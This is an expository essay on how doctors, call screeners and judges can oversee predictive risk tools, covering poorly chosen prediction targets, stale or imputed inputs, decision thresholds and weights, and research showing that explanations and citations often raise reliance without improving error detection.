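Death was a sensible outcome to predict for pneumonia, even though treatment had distorted the records. Developers can also choose the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial system that American health organisations used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

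The developers had used health-care costs as a proxy for illness. Costs are a convenient proxy because sick people tend to cost more and insurers already record what they spend. Among patients with the same score, however, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them. By some measures of accuracy, the proxy still seemed to work well.

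Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is a projection, not a result measured after a hospital made the correction. The difference is still large, even though the choice of which outcome to predict could look like a technical detail.

A more accurate model would not have solved this problem. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and his care costs $5,000. A model that predicted both costs perfectly would rank the first patient far above the second. More training data wouldn't help either, because the model would still be learning to predict the wrong outcome.

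A nurse who thinks the score measures illness might accept the second patient's low score as good news. If she knows it predicts cost, she can ask whether he has had trouble getting care, and she may offer him help anyway. She is much less likely to notice that the same thing is happening to Black patients across the programme. The organisation using the system has to look for that by comparing how well it performs for different groups.

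Outsiders often can't check what an algorithm learned to predict, because companies keep most large-scale algorithms secret. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to data on a system in use. They write that without the training data, the target and the method, researchers can only guess why a disparity arises. A professional with none of this information is even worse off, although a single sentence naming the target would tell her a good deal.

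### A follow-up tool in treatment decisions

A tool can have a sensible target and still be wrong for a particular decision. Mingels traces the misuse of INFLUENCE for choosing primary treatment to Zhao, Larbi and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of interactive and personalized web-based clinical tools*. That paper reviewed tools that guide treatment, so the inadequate recommendations may never have reached a patient. But if researchers comparing such tools can make this mistake, a busy doctor could too.

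Because the tool includes treatments among its inputs, a doctor can compare a patient's predicted risk with and without chemotherapy. The difference mixes the effect of the drug with the differences between the women who received it and those who did not. Past doctors did not assign chemotherapy at random, and often chose it because a patient's cancer was more dangerous. A doctor may be tempted to read the difference in risk as the benefit of chemotherapy, but that would be a mistake.

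Van Maaren and colleagues found that immediate breast reconstruction was associated with less recurrence, which they attribute to women with a better outlook having reconstruction more often. A surgeon who took the association as advice would repeat the asthma mistake. She also couldn't use the tool to decide whether to operate at all, since every woman in the training data had surgery.

The paper on version 3.0 warns that the tool is "explicitly not meant" for treatment decisions because treatments were not assigned at random. A doctor who understands this reason will also be wary of uses that a short list of prohibitions might miss, such as deciding whether a patient can skip radiotherapy.

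### Removal from home and danger today

Allegheny County's screening tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but the call screener's most urgent concern is whether the child is in danger now.

Suppose a neighbour reports that a toddler has no winter coat, and the parents have a long history with child welfare and the courts. The tool might give the call a score of 17. In another call, a teacher reports that a boy came to school with a fresh burn and said his father did it. The boy's family has hardly any records, and the score is 4. The screener might reasonably close the first call and send someone to the boy's home at once. Both scores could still be accurate for families with those records.

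Whether she was wrong about the toddler depends on what she was trying to decide. If a court removes the child from home 18 months later, an audit that uses the tool's target will count her decision as an error. But she had judged only that a missing coat did not justify an investigation that week. To check that judgement, the county would need to know whether the child came to harm soon after the call.

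This does not justify every override. Neglect can build up over years, and a worker who considers each call on its own may miss what a long record shows. If the county wants screeners to consider long-term risk, a screener who ignores a high score because nothing seems urgent has not done part of her job. She may also be wrong about the immediate danger. An agency can distinguish these cases only if it tells workers what they are supposed to decide and asks them to record why they disagreed with the tool.

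The county has partly answered the question by attaching the "mandatory screen-in" label to the highest scores for removal, which treats long-term risk as a reason to investigate now. That may be a good policy, but accurate predictions don't show that it is. Someone has to decide how to weigh a risk over two years against the intrusion of an investigation today.

Removal is also an awkward standard because an agency and a court decide it, normally after an investigation, so the training data reflect which calls earlier workers chose to pursue. Two children in equal danger can have different labels because a worker investigated only one of them. If the county checks overrides by counting only removals, it favors the tool, because developers trained it to predict that outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly avoided this problem, since the faulty scores they studied were wrong by the model's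 own standard.

### Datasheets and the people who read them

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, a standard way to record much of this information. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing how they behave. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the records, and which uses are suitable.

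Datasheets are most useful to developers who are deciding whether to use a dataset. They describe the records, but a professional overseeing a predictive system also needs to know about the model that was later fitted to them. A datasheet for an insurer's billing records could be complete and accurate without mentioning that a company later used costs as a stand-in for illness. The model's developers would have to add which column they chose as the target, which records they dropped, and how they intended the prediction to be used.

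In 2021, Anik and Bunt studied explanations for ordinary users that described a system's training data instead of how it had reached a particular result. They asked people which information about the data they found most useful, then tested their reactions to the explanations in several scenarios. The results suggested that such explanations could affect how much people trusted a system and help them judge whether it was fair.

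Trust is a poor measure of oversight, though. A description of the training data can make someone trust a system more when she should trust it less, perhaps because a large dataset sounds impressive. The description improves oversight only if it makes her better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Mingels notes that researchers have put a lot of effort into technical fixes for flawed datasets but have done little research on how to help users recognise and act on known flaws while they work. Her participants found the written account of the balance between patient groups too technical. They suggested a table, a graph or an interactive display that would compare their patient with the training data.

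Researchers could test such a display fairly directly by giving professionals the same cases with and without it. Some patients would fall outside the training data in ways that made the prediction wrong, and others in ways that left it correct. If the display worked, professionals would override more of the wrong predictions without overriding more of the right ones.

### One unusual patient

Even an excellent description of the training data cannot show that a prediction is right for a particular person, and a prediction may still be right for someone outside the described population. The training data for INFLUENCE 3.0 exclude women who had surgery in a foreign hospital. If a Dutch woman had a standard operation in Belgium and returned home for the rest of her care, her doctor has little reason to think that her cancer will behave differently. The exclusion of men calls for more caution,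 because their disease may differ in ways that the model could not learn from its training data.

A patient can also meet every criterion and be unusual. Of the 49,631 women in the larger group, 1,660 were under 40. About 11% of the whole group had lobular cancer, which begins in the milk-producing glands. If the share was the same among the younger women, about 186 of them had lobular cancer. At the group's average rate, only about six of those 186 would have developed cancer in the other breast. The model can produce a precise-looking risk for a 36-year-old with lobular cancer, but that estimate depends heavily on what happened to women who were older or had other types of tumour.

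She may also differ in a way the registry did not record. Suppose two of her sisters have had breast cancer. Van Maaren and colleagues say that family history and genetic predisposition are key factors in cancer of the other breast, but they could not include either in the model, and they did not design it for women with hereditary breast cancer. Her doctor therefore has good reason to doubt the estimate, but may not have a better one. Another model, PredictCBC-2.0, includes family history and important gene mutations, but its AUC at five years was only 0.65.

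## Inputs: what the system sees and what it misses

A doctor who knows that INFLUENCE has no input for family history can make some allowance for a patient whose sisters have had breast cancer. As well as knowing which inputs a system uses, a professional should be able to find out where each value came from, how old it is, what the software does if it is missing, and whether it is a measurement or somebody's earlier judgement.

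The source of the values matters because a sound formula gives wrong answers when its inputs are wrong. British family doctors use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. In April 2016 TPP, the company behind the records software SystmOne, found that its version of the calculator was mistranslating codes from patients' records. NHS England warned in a letter, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, that scores since 2009 might be wrong wherever the software had filled in the form from the record. Scores were unaffected if a doctor had cleared the form and typed in the values.

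Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the scale in its title. The medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), said that some scores were too high and others too low, but that the overall risk to patients was low. NHS England thought the average error was fairly small. But guidelines recommend offering statins above a risk of 10% if lifestyle changes don't work, so a patient with a risk of 11% whose screen showed 9% could have missed treatment.

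### A breathing rate from the morning

In an invented example, a man is recovering from bowel surgery, and a model estimates his risk of needing intensive care within a day. At 2 p.m. the screen shows 10%, below the 15% that triggers an alert. The nurse at his bedside counts 26 breaths a minute, but the model is still using the 16 that a colleague entered at 6 a.m.

Suppose every five extra breaths multiply the odds by 1.5 in this model. Ten extra breaths then multiply the odds by 2.25, raising them from 1:9 (a 10% risk) to 1:4 (a 20% risk). The system would have raised an alert if it had used the current breathing rate.

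The model also uses lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Nobody has measured the patient's lactate, so the software has filled in the ward's median, 1.2. If a value of 3.2 would double the odds, that value and the new breathing rate would together bring his risk to 33%.

A nurse who sees only "10%" has no way to notice either problem. She would have a much better chance with this beneath the score:

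| Input | Value used | Source and age | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 16 a minute | Nurse's entry, 8 hours old | Overdue, expected every 4 hours |
| Lactate | 1.2 (assumed) | No result, ward median | Risk would be 18% at a lactate of 3.2 |
| Heart rate | 96 a minute | Monitor, 5 minutes old | None |
| Blood culture | Ordered | Doctor's order, 40 minutes old | No result yet |

The nurse can correct the breathing rate herself. She also learns from the lactate warning that a blood test could take the patient over the alert threshold even before she makes that correction, so she has good reason to ask for the test.

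Filling in a missing value with the ward's median is crude. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a model for nausea after surgery that calculated the risk while the patient was under anaesthetic, when the doctor could no longer ask about missing information. The paper recommends estimating a missing value from what is known about the patient rather than dropping the input or using an overall average. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, propose switching to a smaller model that works without the missing input.

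Either way, the professional should know that the software has filled in missing values with estimates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with Covid-19, suggests one way to show this. The software draws several plausible values for each missing one and calculates a risk from each, and the screen can then show the range of risks as well as the average. A risk of "10%, range 7% to 18%" would, and should, make a nurse less comfortable than a plain 10%.

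It also helps to know why a value is missing. A device may have failed to transmit it, as *missForestPredict* points out, or nobody may have thought the test necessary. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics and found that those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy ones. Filling in a missing result with the average from tested patients may therefore make a patient look sicker than they are if their doctor saw no need for the test.

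An up-to-date value can also mislead. Some of the patients with faulty QRISK2 scores were already taking statins, which lower cholesterol, a factor doctors consider when assessing this risk. When these patients' new scores came out below 10%, doctors could not tell whether they had never needed the drug or it was working. NHS England advised doctors to admit this to their patients.

### Inputs that record a judgement

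The blood culture in the table is a different kind of input from the heart rate. A doctor orders one because she suspects an infection, so the order records her opinion. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) calls such inputs "clinician-initiated". This group includes the decision to order an unusual test but not the test's result, because that depends on the patient's body.

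One study tested how well a model could predict from doctors' actions alone. It trained neural networks on the billing records of 42.9 million American hospital admissions, using basic facts about the patient and hospital plus the first day's charges. The charges show, for example, that a doctor ordered a heart test, but not the result. The networks predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records, including test results and notes. The comparison is rough because the published model was tuned to two hospitals, while the billing data came from 973. Even so, a model can apparently predict very well by picking up what doctors already think.

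A model's score is less useful to doctors when it depends on their own orders. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she fears a serious condition. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but the model still gives a high risk because she ordered the test. If she doesn't know that orders are inputs, she may start looking for another danger when the score only reflects her earlier suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that a widely used sepsis model with antibiotics among its inputs did no better than chance before doctors had ordered tests or treatment, although it also had less data that early.

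Child-welfare records contain judgements that are harder to recognise. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites research on tools that used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. A mother may have been "uncooperative" because a previous caseworker was rude to her, and that caseworker's opinion can still raise her score years later. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) points out that two workers can rate the same family differently on such items, which gives the family different scores.

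Even one worker's ratings may not agree with her own notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) compared a risk form with case notes by the caseworkers who had filled it in, and found that the scores did not match the risk described in the notes. More than 30 American states had adopted the form, and developers have reused it in more complex systems. For inputs like these, a screen should show who made the judgement and when, so that a colleague can look up the reasons.

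### What only the professional knows

Unobservables are facts about a case that the professional can know but the model does not receive. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses inputs *X* to predict an outcome *Y*. Other facts, *Z*, also influence *Y* but are not available to the model, and the decision-maker can often see some of them.

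A daughter might tell the nurse that her father, normally a great talker, has hardly spoken since breakfast. The model has his temperature but no record of this change. Unobservables, the information that people have and the model lacks, can also be ordinary data. Holstein and colleagues mention a model that predicts recovery from coma after a cardiac arrest using the brain's electrical activity, while the doctor may also have other test results.

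At a child-welfare hotline, the main thing the system misses is the content of the call. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a tool similar to Allegheny's, explains that the text of a new referral never reaches the state's servers, so the developers could not use it. A teacher's description of a fresh burn, for example, has no effect on the score. The tool has several hundred inputs, but most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection.

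Suppose a tool counts two missed hearings against a defendant, and his lawyer produces a hospital record showing that he was in surgery on one of those days. The tool has no data on why hearings were missed, so the judge can fairly treat the score as too high.

A fact the model lacks, *Z*, is useful only if it influences the outcome, *Y*. The same judge may notice that the defendant won't look at her and conclude that he plans to run. She would need to check her past decisions to find out whether eye contact is related to turning up to court.

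Unobservables can also distort the model before anyone uses it, because earlier workers chose which calls to investigate. Suppose they investigated families with few records only when the caller's account was frightening. Families with few records would then look unusually dangerous in the training data. Holstein and colleagues note that the statistical corrections for this problem assume that the people making the decisions had no relevant information the model lacks. That assumption is hard to believe at a hotline, where workers hear the call.

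### Counting a fact twice

A professional should adjust her estimate for a fact the model lacks, but not for one it has already taken into account. Suppose 10% of defendants with no missed hearing on record fail to appear, which is odds of 1 to 9, and one earlier missed hearing multiplies those odds by four. The correct odds for a defendant who has missed one hearing are then 4 to 9, a risk of about 31%.

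If missed hearings are among the tool's inputs, it will show 31%, and the judge should leave that figure alone. If she counts the missed hearing again by multiplying the odds by four, she gets 16 to 9, or 64%. If the tool doesn't have that input, it will show 10%. If she assumes that the figure already reflects the missed hearing, she will stay at 10%, about a third of the right figure. She needs to know which inputs the tool uses to avoid both mistakes.

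Call screeners can similarly easily mistake one piece of evidence for two. When past contact with child protection drives the score, a high score and a long case file are largely the same evidence. When a sepsis score rises after a doctor orders a blood culture, the rise may also just reflect the suspicion that led her to order it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people who treat a prediction as independent of what they already know, when the two overlap, can decide worse with an informative prediction than without it. There is some evidence that professionals do this. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, summarised in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap with what they already knew.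 Telling them to trust the software more would address the first error but could easily make the second worse.

### When Allegheny's inputs were wrong

Allegheny County's faulty database queries gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to see what professionals do when inputs fail without warning. They studied 11,802 referrals, leaving out calls that the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. For each referral, they had the score displayed to the worker and a score they recalculated later. They compared calls with similar displayed scores. If workers had followed the displayed score alone, they would have investigated the same share of these calls whether the score was right or wrong.

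Among calls that showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers did less well with scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all calls labeled "mandatory screen-in" and a smaller majority, 57%, of those labeled that way by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken labels, the gap between right and wrong labels was somewhat larger than nine points.

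The study can't show that the workers noticed the errors, and they may have corrected many scores without realising that anything was wrong with them. A worker who read the family's file and never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because the file contained the correct history. The workers did not ignore the tool altogether, though. Of the calls that met the standard for the label, they investigated 58% before the county introduced it and 71% afterwards.

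They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score, an advantage that other professionals may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer workers would do as well. Nobody assigned the errors at random or varied the workers' access to the files, so the study can't separate the effects of experience, the call and the records. The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard because it sometimes reflected later changes in the record, such as a different adult named as the perpetrator, though the researchers think this mattered less than the false zeros.

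Allegheny's workers were better at correcting scores that were too low, but professionals elsewhere may catch different errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

### How much of the list to show

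The obvious objection to showing inputs is that there are too many. Allegheny's records contain hundreds of items about each case, and the county built the tool because workers couldn't use them all systematically. Printing every value beside the score would leave workers with the same problem.

This objection is much stronger against showing input values than against listing the inputs. A page that groups the inputs by kind and names important missing information takes a few minutes to read and needs to change only when the model does. A call screener who has read it knows that the tool includes earlier referrals and leaves out today's call, which is enough to prevent a lot of double counting.

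Designers can show only the input values that are missing, old or unusual. Holstein and colleagues cite experiments in which simple warnings about unusual cases showed some promise. But "unusual" needs a strict definition. If it means the most extreme 2% of values, a model with 300 inputs will produce about six warnings per case, and busy professionals will soon stop reading them. Designers would do better to warn only when a plausible different value would move the score across a threshold, as with the lactate.

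Even a well-designed set of warnings would probably have missed Allegheny's fault, because a count of zero earlier referrals is neither missing nor old, and it is normal for many families. The software has to distinguish a search that found no records from one that failed, and the county has to watch for a sudden rise in zeros across all its cases. A worker could catch the error in a single case if the screen always showed the few most influential inputs, however ordinary they looked. Someone who had just read about five earlier referrals would find "Earlier referrals: 0" odd.

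She might also see the zero and not bother to open the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their study can't show which is more likely because Allegheny's workers saw no inputs at all. An agency that adds such a display should check whether its workers still consult the records.

The other objection is that workers could game the score, which is why Allegheny told its workers so little. This is a real danger when professionals enter the inputs themselves, as with the risk form that Saxena and Sage studied, because a worker who wants a particular result can adjust her answers to get it. The danger is smaller when the values come from databases that she can't edit. Allegheny's workers could still change a score by leaving a relative off the referral, but they had worked that out without a list of inputs. An organisation can log every change and every repeated run,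 and it can tell professionals which inputs a model uses without publishing the exact points for each one.

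## Decision rules: weights, thresholds and prescribed actions

Two hospitals can run the same model on the same inputs and still treat the same patient differently, because a prediction is only one part of a decision rule. The rule also includes a threshold and a prescribed response. Weights determine how much each input adds to a score, and score bands group the totals into a few levels. Statisticians can estimate the weights from past records, but they can't determine the threshold or the response from those records, because both depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on what the organisation can do to help.

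### Nine facts about a defendant

Judges who use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can look up how it assigns every point, whereas Allegheny's call screeners had to guess how their tool scored a family. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, developed the PSA to inform decisions about people awaiting trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) is an initiative that helps courts use it. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the scoring in four pages. The owner of COMPAS, a commercial alternative, refuses to share that tool's factors and weights, according to research quoted by NAPSA, the American association of pretrial agencies.

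The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict three outcomes: a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a hearing last year.

| Fact | Points for a missed hearing | Points for a new arrest | Points for a new violent arrest |
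|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | Not used | 2 | Not used |
| Current charge is not violent | Not used | Not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | Not used |
| **Total** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result the judge sees** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The PSA converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6 and adds a "violence flag" if the third total is at least 4.

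A judge who knows the weights can see that five of the man's seven points for a new arrest come from his age and the pending charge. If he were a year older, he would have five points and a score of 4. The weights also explain changes that would otherwise be puzzling. For example, if a court releases a 22-year-old, he misses a hearing for the first time, and police arrest him for it after his 23rd birthday, he gains one point for the missed hearing but loses two for his age, so his total for a new arrest goes down.

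Knowing the weights can also lead a judge to make a mistake. If the prosecutor plans to drop the man's pending charge, the judge can subtract its three points and get a score of 3 instead of 5. But the records used to set the weights presumably included pending charges that never led to a conviction, so the three points may already account for that possibility.

### The same scores in two counties

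Courts must use the PSA's standard definitions, but they fill in some details themselves, and these can change a score. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), each jurisdiction lists its own violent offences and names its own data sources. Jurisdictions also differ on whether a case ends with a guilty plea or with the sentence. Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old woman who has pleaded guilty to an earlier misdemeanour but has not yet been sentenced, and who has no other record. In a county where the plea ends the case, she has a prior conviction, which adds one point towards her new-arrest score and converts to a 2. In a county where the sentence ends it, she has a pending charge, which adds three points and converts to a 3.

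The PSA does not recommend release, detention or any conditions, which are matters of law and local policy. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks each jurisdiction to draw up a grid that assigns a release level to every pair of scores, and a table of conditions for each level. For the man with scores of 4 and 5, one county might choose text-message reminders and a monthly phone call, while another might choose weekly in-person visits and a curfew. A judge uses the grid only after deciding under state law to release someone, so it does not cover detention.

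Local policymakers also decide which charges justify a departure from the grid. A 30-year-old with no record who is charged with a serious violent crime gets the lowest possible score on both scales. He doesn't get a violence flag either, because the flag requires four points and a violent charge adds only two. Many jurisdictions therefore advise judges to consider stricter conditions for such charges, whatever the scores. APPR recommends keeping these exceptions few, so that most cases still follow the grid.

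When a county first adopts the PSA, nobody knows how well the scores will predict behaviour there. In the places where researchers developed and tested the tool, people with the lowest scores succeeded about 90% of the time. A new county has to start from figures like these and revise its grid once it has its own figures.

A county also needs evidence that the conditions it sets work. APPR reports that reminders improve court appearance rates by about 30% to 50%. Monitoring has a weaker record. Two studies found that monitoring people at low risk either made no difference or made failure more likely. A county could therefore score someone correctly and still do harm by choosing the wrong response.

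The *PSA Scoring App* combines the scores with the county's own matrix, so a judge could easily mistake the whole result for a research finding. APPR calls the matrix's conditions "presumptive", meaning a starting point for a typical person with those scores, and doesn't want judges to treat them as recommendations. But it cites a study in which judges usually followed the matrix, so the people who write the matrix probably have a lot of influence over what happens to a defendant.

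### Where a threshold comes from

Every such grid contains thresholds, the pairs of scores at which the county begins to require phone calls or visits. When a model gives a calibrated risk, there is a standard way to work out where the threshold should be.

Take a group of people who all have the same risk, *p*. If a hospital acts on everyone in the group, a share 1 − *p* of them did not need it, and each needless action has a cost, C(FP), where FP stands for false positive. If the hospital acts on nobody, it misses a share *p* who did need help, and each miss has a cost, C(FN), for false negative. Counting correct decisions as free, acting costs less on average when

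(1 − *p*) × C(FP) < *p* × C(FN).

Adding *p* × C(FP) to both sides gives C(FP) < *p* × (C(FP) + C(FN)). The hospital should therefore act when

*p* > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless action, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 15% risk, and each needless treatment counts as one unit of harm. Treating them all means 85 needless treatments, or 85 units of harm. Treating none means 15 misses, which add up to 135 units if each miss counts as nine and 60 if each counts as four. A hospital that counts a miss as nine should therefore treat these patients, and one that counts it as four should not, even though their models predict the same risk.

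Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to describe how the choice of scoring method determines the best action. Someone still has to choose how heavily to count each kind of error, and people can disagree about that choice.

The formula also works in reverse. A threshold *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a needless action. Guidelines that recommend offering statins at a 10% risk therefore imply a ratio of nine, whether or not anyone intended it, and a 5% threshold would imply a ratio of 19. Allegheny's "mandatory screen-in" label is harder to interpret. Its cutoff is a score of 18, which marks the top 15% of predicted risks, so a worker can't tell from it what chance of removal the county thinks is high enough to justify an investigation.

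The harm counted for a miss should include only harm that acting would have prevented. If the ratio of nine assumes that treatment always works, but it works only half the time, the ratio falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%. The first hospital should then not treat patients with a predicted risk of 15%. It should also not treat them if the model is badly calibrated and only 8% of such patients have the outcome.

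### Who chose the threshold, and why

A doctor needs to know why an alert appears at 10% to judge when to override it. Suppose the hospital chose 10% because it considered a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy for a typical patient. The doctor is treating a frail man for whom a biopsy would be three times as harmful as usual. With harms of 3 for a needless biopsy and 9 for a missed cancer, the right threshold for him is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, so she has a good reason not to order a biopsy when his risk is 15%. If the hospital had already set a separate threshold for frail patients, adjusting it again for his frailty would count the same harm twice.

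Doctors can also count caution twice. A cautious doctor might order biopsies at a predicted risk of 6%, without realising that the hospital's 10% threshold already treats a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At 6%, she is treating it as almost 16 times as bad. She may have good reasons, but they apply to every patient, so she should take them to whoever set the threshold. If she overrides the alert one patient at a time, treatment will depend on which doctor is on duty.

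Some thresholds have little to do with the harm of a missed case or a false alarm. A hospital might choose 10% because its emergency team can see only 20 patients a day and that threshold produces about 20 alerts. A patient at 9% is not much safer than one at 10%, so a nurse with time to spare could sensibly check on him. The threshold might also be the supplier's default, in which case perhaps nobody at the hospital has compared those harms.

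Professionals also need to know who set a threshold, because those people may not be harmed by both kinds of mistake. According to APPR, the group that writes a release matrix usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, court and jail staff, police and victim services. A missed hearing makes trouble for many of them. Needless monitoring costs the county money, but the defendant loses some of his freedom and sometimes also has to pay for the monitoring.

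An organisation could put most of this in a short note beside the alert: "Set by the cancer committee, March 2026. Treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy in a typical patient." Doctors would then know what judgement the alert is based on and whom to call if they disagreed with it.

### What people do with visible weights

Showing the weights beside each prediction could help professionals spot a bad one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight, with the same predictions in both cases.

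People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions better. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without weights followed theirs, although nearly everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected the price less than those who did not, even though the weights should have made the error obvious by showing that the model added $350,000 for the third bathroom.

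The extra numbers probably distracted participants from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the gap between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who saw no warning, people who saw the weights again did worse. Participants who saw the warning corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a clear difference.

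The participants were members of the public using an unfamiliar model, and a judge who has used the same nine factors for years might do better. Still, the results favour giving professionals a page of weights to read in advance over showing them a panel of numbers beside every case. The results don't support keeping the weights secret, because the researchers could invent an apartment that the model would get wrong only by reading its weights, and a hospital's own testers could devise test cases in the same way.

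### Heatmaps, reasons and citations

Many models are too complicated for anyone to read in this way, so developers add an explanation to each output afterwards. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart surgery, describes two common methods. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs, so a surgeon can see how much kidney function, for instance, added to a patient's predicted risk. LIME fits a simple model to cases very close to the patient's. For images, developers often use a heatmap, which highlights the areas that most influenced the output.

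Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial of heatmaps that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heatmaps.

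The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the fall was 9.1 points with heatmaps, and the small difference could easily be chance. Some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density. But a doctor who saw a bright patch over a bone had to work out that the model was responding to bone density, that low density is a sign of age, and that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that a model could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reports, so most had little reason to look for a problem.

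Research since then has mostly found that explanations make people agree with a system more often without making them better at catching its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

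An improvement in average accuracy can hide a failure to catch more errors. If the system in that experiment were right nine times out of ten, the share of good decisions would rise from about 67% to 71% on those figures, even though people caught no more errors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, found that explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 79.9% to 82.7%. That benefits patients, but the overall figure does not show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong advice, and 20 of them did worse with explanations.

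Other doctors have gained less from explanations. The recent review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap-style explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In a trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, but correct ones did not significantly help.

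Citations can have an even stronger effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians received advice from a language model. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer 77% of the time if a citation supported the advice and 34% of the time if none did. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 35% of the time if a citation supported the advice, compared with 92% if none did. The researchers seem to have sorted existing answers by their citations rather than adding citations at random, so the questions with and without supporting citations may have differed in other ways. Even so, doctors should probably be warier of references they haven't opened.

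An explanation may also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people planning nurses' shifts. When explanations were on the screen, participants looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They liked having the explanations but accepted about as much advice as before.

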